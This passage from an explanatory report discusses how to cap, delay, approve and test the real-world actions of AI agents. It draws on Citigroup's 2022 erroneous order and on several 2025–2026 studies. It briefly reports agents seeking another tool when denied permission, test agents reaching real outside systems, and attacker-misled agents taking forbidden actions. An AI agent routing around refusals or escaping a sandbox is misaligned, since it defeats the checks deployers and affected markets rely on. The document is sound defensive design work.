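Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, apply the idea of a sandbox to whole markets. Their "sandbox economy" is a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. They call it permeable if it can affect the human economy and be affected by it. A completely sealed sandbox would be useless because its agents could never book a real hotel or buy real equipment, but if it were fully open, a crash among agents could spread to everyone else. They therefore want guardrails at the boundary. These need to be in place before trading starts because agents act too fast for people to supervise each step.

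One possible guardrail is a separate currency for agents. They could trade in it freely among themselves, but people would oversee its exchange for ordinary money or for a "real-world action budget". Suppose the operator converts at most 5,000 dollars' worth a day for purchases of one small company's shares. If the agents have no other money, together they can't buy more than that in a day, however many there are. The operator could scale this limit to the market without needing to see the agents' trades with one another.

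A boundary based on money limits only spending, so agents also need a budget for messages. The boundary also fails if agents can get ordinary money elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single organisation controls how permeable an agent economy is, and they expect a permeable one to develop by default. Their proposal includes no experiment and no budget sizes.

In 2026, AI agents in supposedly isolated tests reached real outside systems, so limits should stay on even when everyone believes the environment is simulated. Circle's spending rules don't apply on test networks, so a deployer who tests an agent there needs a separate cap.

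### Citigroup's order of May 2, 2022

A check outside the model can still fail, as happened with an order at the bank Citigroup. A human trader and conventional software caused the error, not an AI agent. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

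The trader looked at a field that normally shows an order's value. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. A warning box then appeared with 711 messages, but only the first 18 were visible unless the trader scrolled. The trader overrode every warning the software allowed traders to override.

| Check | Type | What happened |
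|---|---|---|
| More than 2 billion dollars or 200 million shares in one company | Could not be overridden | Stopped 58 orders worth 248 billion dollars |
| More than 30% of a share's average daily volume | Warning | The trader overrode it |
| More than 100 million dollars in total | Warning | It could not show the total because market data were missing, and the trader overrode it |
| Final confirmation showing a total of about 196 billion dollars | Question | The trader clicked "OK" |
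| Price has moved 15% since the order arrived | Automatic suspension | Stopped only 8 orders, worth 2.4 billion dollars |

After a few more rejections, $189 billion of orders reached a program that spread its sales over the day. Further controls suspended most of them, but the program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest, 14 minutes after placing the order. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £62 million.

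The bank already had a scaled limit on another route to the market. There, the same software blocked any order above 95% of a share's average daily volume, and no trader could override it. The FCA found that this block would have stopped every order. A firm limit on the total value of a group of orders had also applied at Citigroup's New York desk since 2013, but nobody had extended it to London. In March 2020, staff raised the limit on price movements from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the error.

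People monitoring the orders didn't catch the mistake either. The team responsible was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts. A third team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and that team's email arrived 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that the bank had tested each system separately and never followed an order through all of them.

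Citigroup has since added the 95% block on this route, along with a $4 billion limit on a group of orders and a lower limit for each company. These controls catch typing errors but are far too loose to stop orders from moving the price too much. At a daily volatility of 2%, the square-root law predicts that an order for 95% of a day's volume would move the price by about 1.6%, three times a tolerance of 0.5%, though the law is unreliable for orders that large. A deployer therefore needs a loose block for obvious mistakes and a much tighter cap for ordinary orders.

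### Refusing or delaying

The simplest response when an agent reaches its limit is to refuse further actions. The check returns an error that says how much the agent has used and when more becomes available. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another way when somebody denies them permission. An agent that can't post a comment might open an issue with the same text. The check should therefore count actions with the same effect together, whichever tool the agent uses.

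Blocking an action partway through a task can leave things worse than before the task began. In 2018, Citigroup planned to buy and sell 3.5 million shares of one company simultaneously, to transfer a client's holding from another bank. That was 1.5 times the share's average daily volume. The PRA reports that the exchange rejected the purchase because it exceeded the maximum size for one order. Staff split it and placed an order to buy 2 million shares in the closing auction with no price limit. They noticed too late that the exchange had also rejected the matching sale. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

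An agent should ask for the whole task's allowance before it starts. If renaming a wiki page also means correcting 40 links and only 30 edits remain, the agent should wait. For tasks of unknown length, the deployer can set aside part of the allowance for finishing or undoing the work. GitHub lets an agent make one action run only if another succeeds, but it doesn't undo actions that have already succeeded. An agent that reaches its limit partway through buying shares should usually keep them and report that it has stopped, because selling them would disturb the market a second time.

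Delay suits work that can wait, such as bug fixes or routine edits. GitHub enforces a gap of 10 seconds between assignments of work to agents and 5 seconds between the workflows that an agent starts, and projects can't turn these delays off. A 10-second gap still allows 8,640 actions a day, so the total also needs a cap. A delay can also give people time to notice a mistake. At Citigroup, the program that spread sales over the day had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion when the trader cancelled the orders. Before releasing a delayed request, the check should measure the environment again and determine whether the agent still needs the action.

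### Asking a person

A human approver can allow exceptions that the author of a fixed rule couldn't foresee, but people who receive many requests stop reading them. In the screening for a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only 3 of 16 participants read permission requests carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking.

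The content of an approval request also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each approved or rejected 12 actions. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set, such as a ban on sending raw invoice data to an auditor. Many of these looked harmless on their own and broke the restriction only because of what the agent had done earlier.

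| What the volunteer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

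Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary added a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this gain could be due to chance because the range of plausible values included zero. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the forbidden actions. They might do worse at work, where forbidden requests are rarer and people see many more than 12 requests.

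For a scaled limit, a request for approval should state the total effect, not just the next action. A reviewer learns little from "Buy 500 dollars' worth of shares?" but has a reason to hesitate if the request adds, "This would bring today's purchases to 9% of the usual volume and raise the price by about 0.5%."

A deployer can reduce approval requests by letting the agent act freely within its cap and ask a person only about exceptions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut its coding agent's requests by 84%. Automatic approval is safe only if the sandbox is set up correctly.

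The person who approves an exception should not be the one who wants the action done. At Citigroup, a trader could override warnings about their own order. At Anthropic, engineers can bypass the deletion check, but the bypass doesn't work inside an agent's session, so the agent has to ask a person to run the command. If an action would exceed the environment's tolerance, the environment operator has to approve it.

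### Charging a fee

An environment operator could also let agents exceed a basic allowance for a fee. The economist Martin Weitzman compared prices with fixed quantities in 1974, long before AI agents. His question was which works better when a regulator doesn't know exactly how much an activity is worth to the people who do it. If it is worth more than expected, a fee lets them do more of it, while a cap keeps the amount the same. In a simple version with straight-line costs and benefits, the fee's advantage over the cap is:

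advantage of the fee = σ² × (b − d) / (2b²)

b is how quickly the value of one more action falls as agents take more actions, and d is how quickly the harm from one more action rises. σ is the typical size of the regulator's error about the value of one more action. The fee is better if b is larger than d, and the cap is better if d is larger.

Suppose a website's owner wants agents to send 10 requests a second in total. If b is 1 and σ is 2, a fee meant to produce 10 requests will typically produce about 8 or 12. On a large site with plenty of spare capacity, d might be 0.25, and the fee is better by 1.5 under the formula. On a small site close to overload, d might be 4, and the cap is better by 6. The value of d is high near overload because waiting times climb steeply there, as in the queue formula used earlier.

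Fragile environments need a cap, but a fee can work in sturdy ones. An operator can also combine the two by charging a fee for actions up to an absolute cap. A fee doesn't compensate the people harmed unless they receive the money.

Websites can request payment with a standard reply, code 402. TechInformed's *AWS lets AI agents pay through Stripe and Coinbase* reports that AWS's service can make these payments without interrupting the agent. Unless the agent considers the cost, the fee may have no effect on it until the session's budget runs out.

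Exchanges could base fees on trading behaviour instead of volume. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) suggest fees that rise with the number of orders a trader sends for each completed trade. Such a fee would discourage agents from filling an order book with orders they mean to cancel, though the study did not test it.

### Testing the limit

A deployer can start with a replay, which applies the limit to records of past actions and market conditions. The records should include bad days and periods when data were missing. The deployer then counts the harmless actions the limit would have blocked and the harmful ones it would have allowed.

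Suppose a replay contains 1,000 orders, 20 of them harmful, and the limit blocks 18 of the harmful orders and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. It has caught 90% of the harmful orders and wrongly blocked only 5% of the harmless ones, yet 73% of the blocked orders were harmless. A deployer who looked only at the blocked orders might loosen a limit that is working well. Small tests can make a limit look better than it is. A limit that blocks all of 30 independent harmful test actions could still miss nearly 10% of such actions in the long run.

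To count errors, the deployer has to decide which orders were harmful without using the formula that set the cap. If the deployer uses the square-root law both to set the cap and to judge harm, the cap will look accurate even where the law is wrong. Comparing records of the order book from before and after each trade provides a separate check, at least for the immediate effect.

Hossain and colleagues show how to build test cases. They wrote 36 pairs of tasks, each with a harmless version and one in which an attacker misleads the agent, and kept 24 pairs for the final test. Their automatic monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, one agent carried out a forbidden action in 5.0% of cases, down from 43.3%, and completed only slightly fewer harmless tasks.

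The deployer should also try to make the whole system fail, from the agent's request to the receiving service.

| Test | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Split one large order into 100 small ones. | The check stops them when their total reaches the cap. |
| Send two requests at the same moment. | They can't both use the last of the allowance. |
| Disconnect the data feed. | The check refuses or applies the smallest size class. |
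| Restart the agent. | The amount already used still counts. |
| Repeat a refused action with another tool. | The check refuses again. |
| Feed in ten times the usual trading volume. | The cap rises by no more than the permitted step. |

After that, the agent can run in a preview mode, like the one in GitHub's workflows, which records the actions the agent would have taken without carrying them out. A preview shows how often the limit would apply but not how people or markets would react. To learn that, the deployer needs a small live trial, run with the environment operator's agreement and at perhaps a tenth of the planned cap. In a community, the reviewers can report how long they spent on the agent's work. In a thin market, even a trial order may move the price, so the deployer should start with the smallest order the market accepts.

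Many tests of trading agents can't show whether a limit protects a market. Aldridge and colleagues trained agents on past cryptocurrency prices, which the agents' trades never changed. They acknowledge that their study can't show how trades move a market. In such a test, an agent could buy a hundred times a stock's daily trading volume without raising its price. Every order would seem harmless, so a cap could only be wrong by blocking too much, and having no cap would appear best.

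Tests in large markets have a similar weakness. *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well agents traded shares in the Nasdaq-100 and SSE 50 indexes and ten major cryptocurrencies. An agent that passes such a test may still seriously damage the market for a share that trades a few times a day. To test a cap for thin markets, a deployer needs a simulated order book with few orders, where the agent's trades use up those orders and other traders can react.
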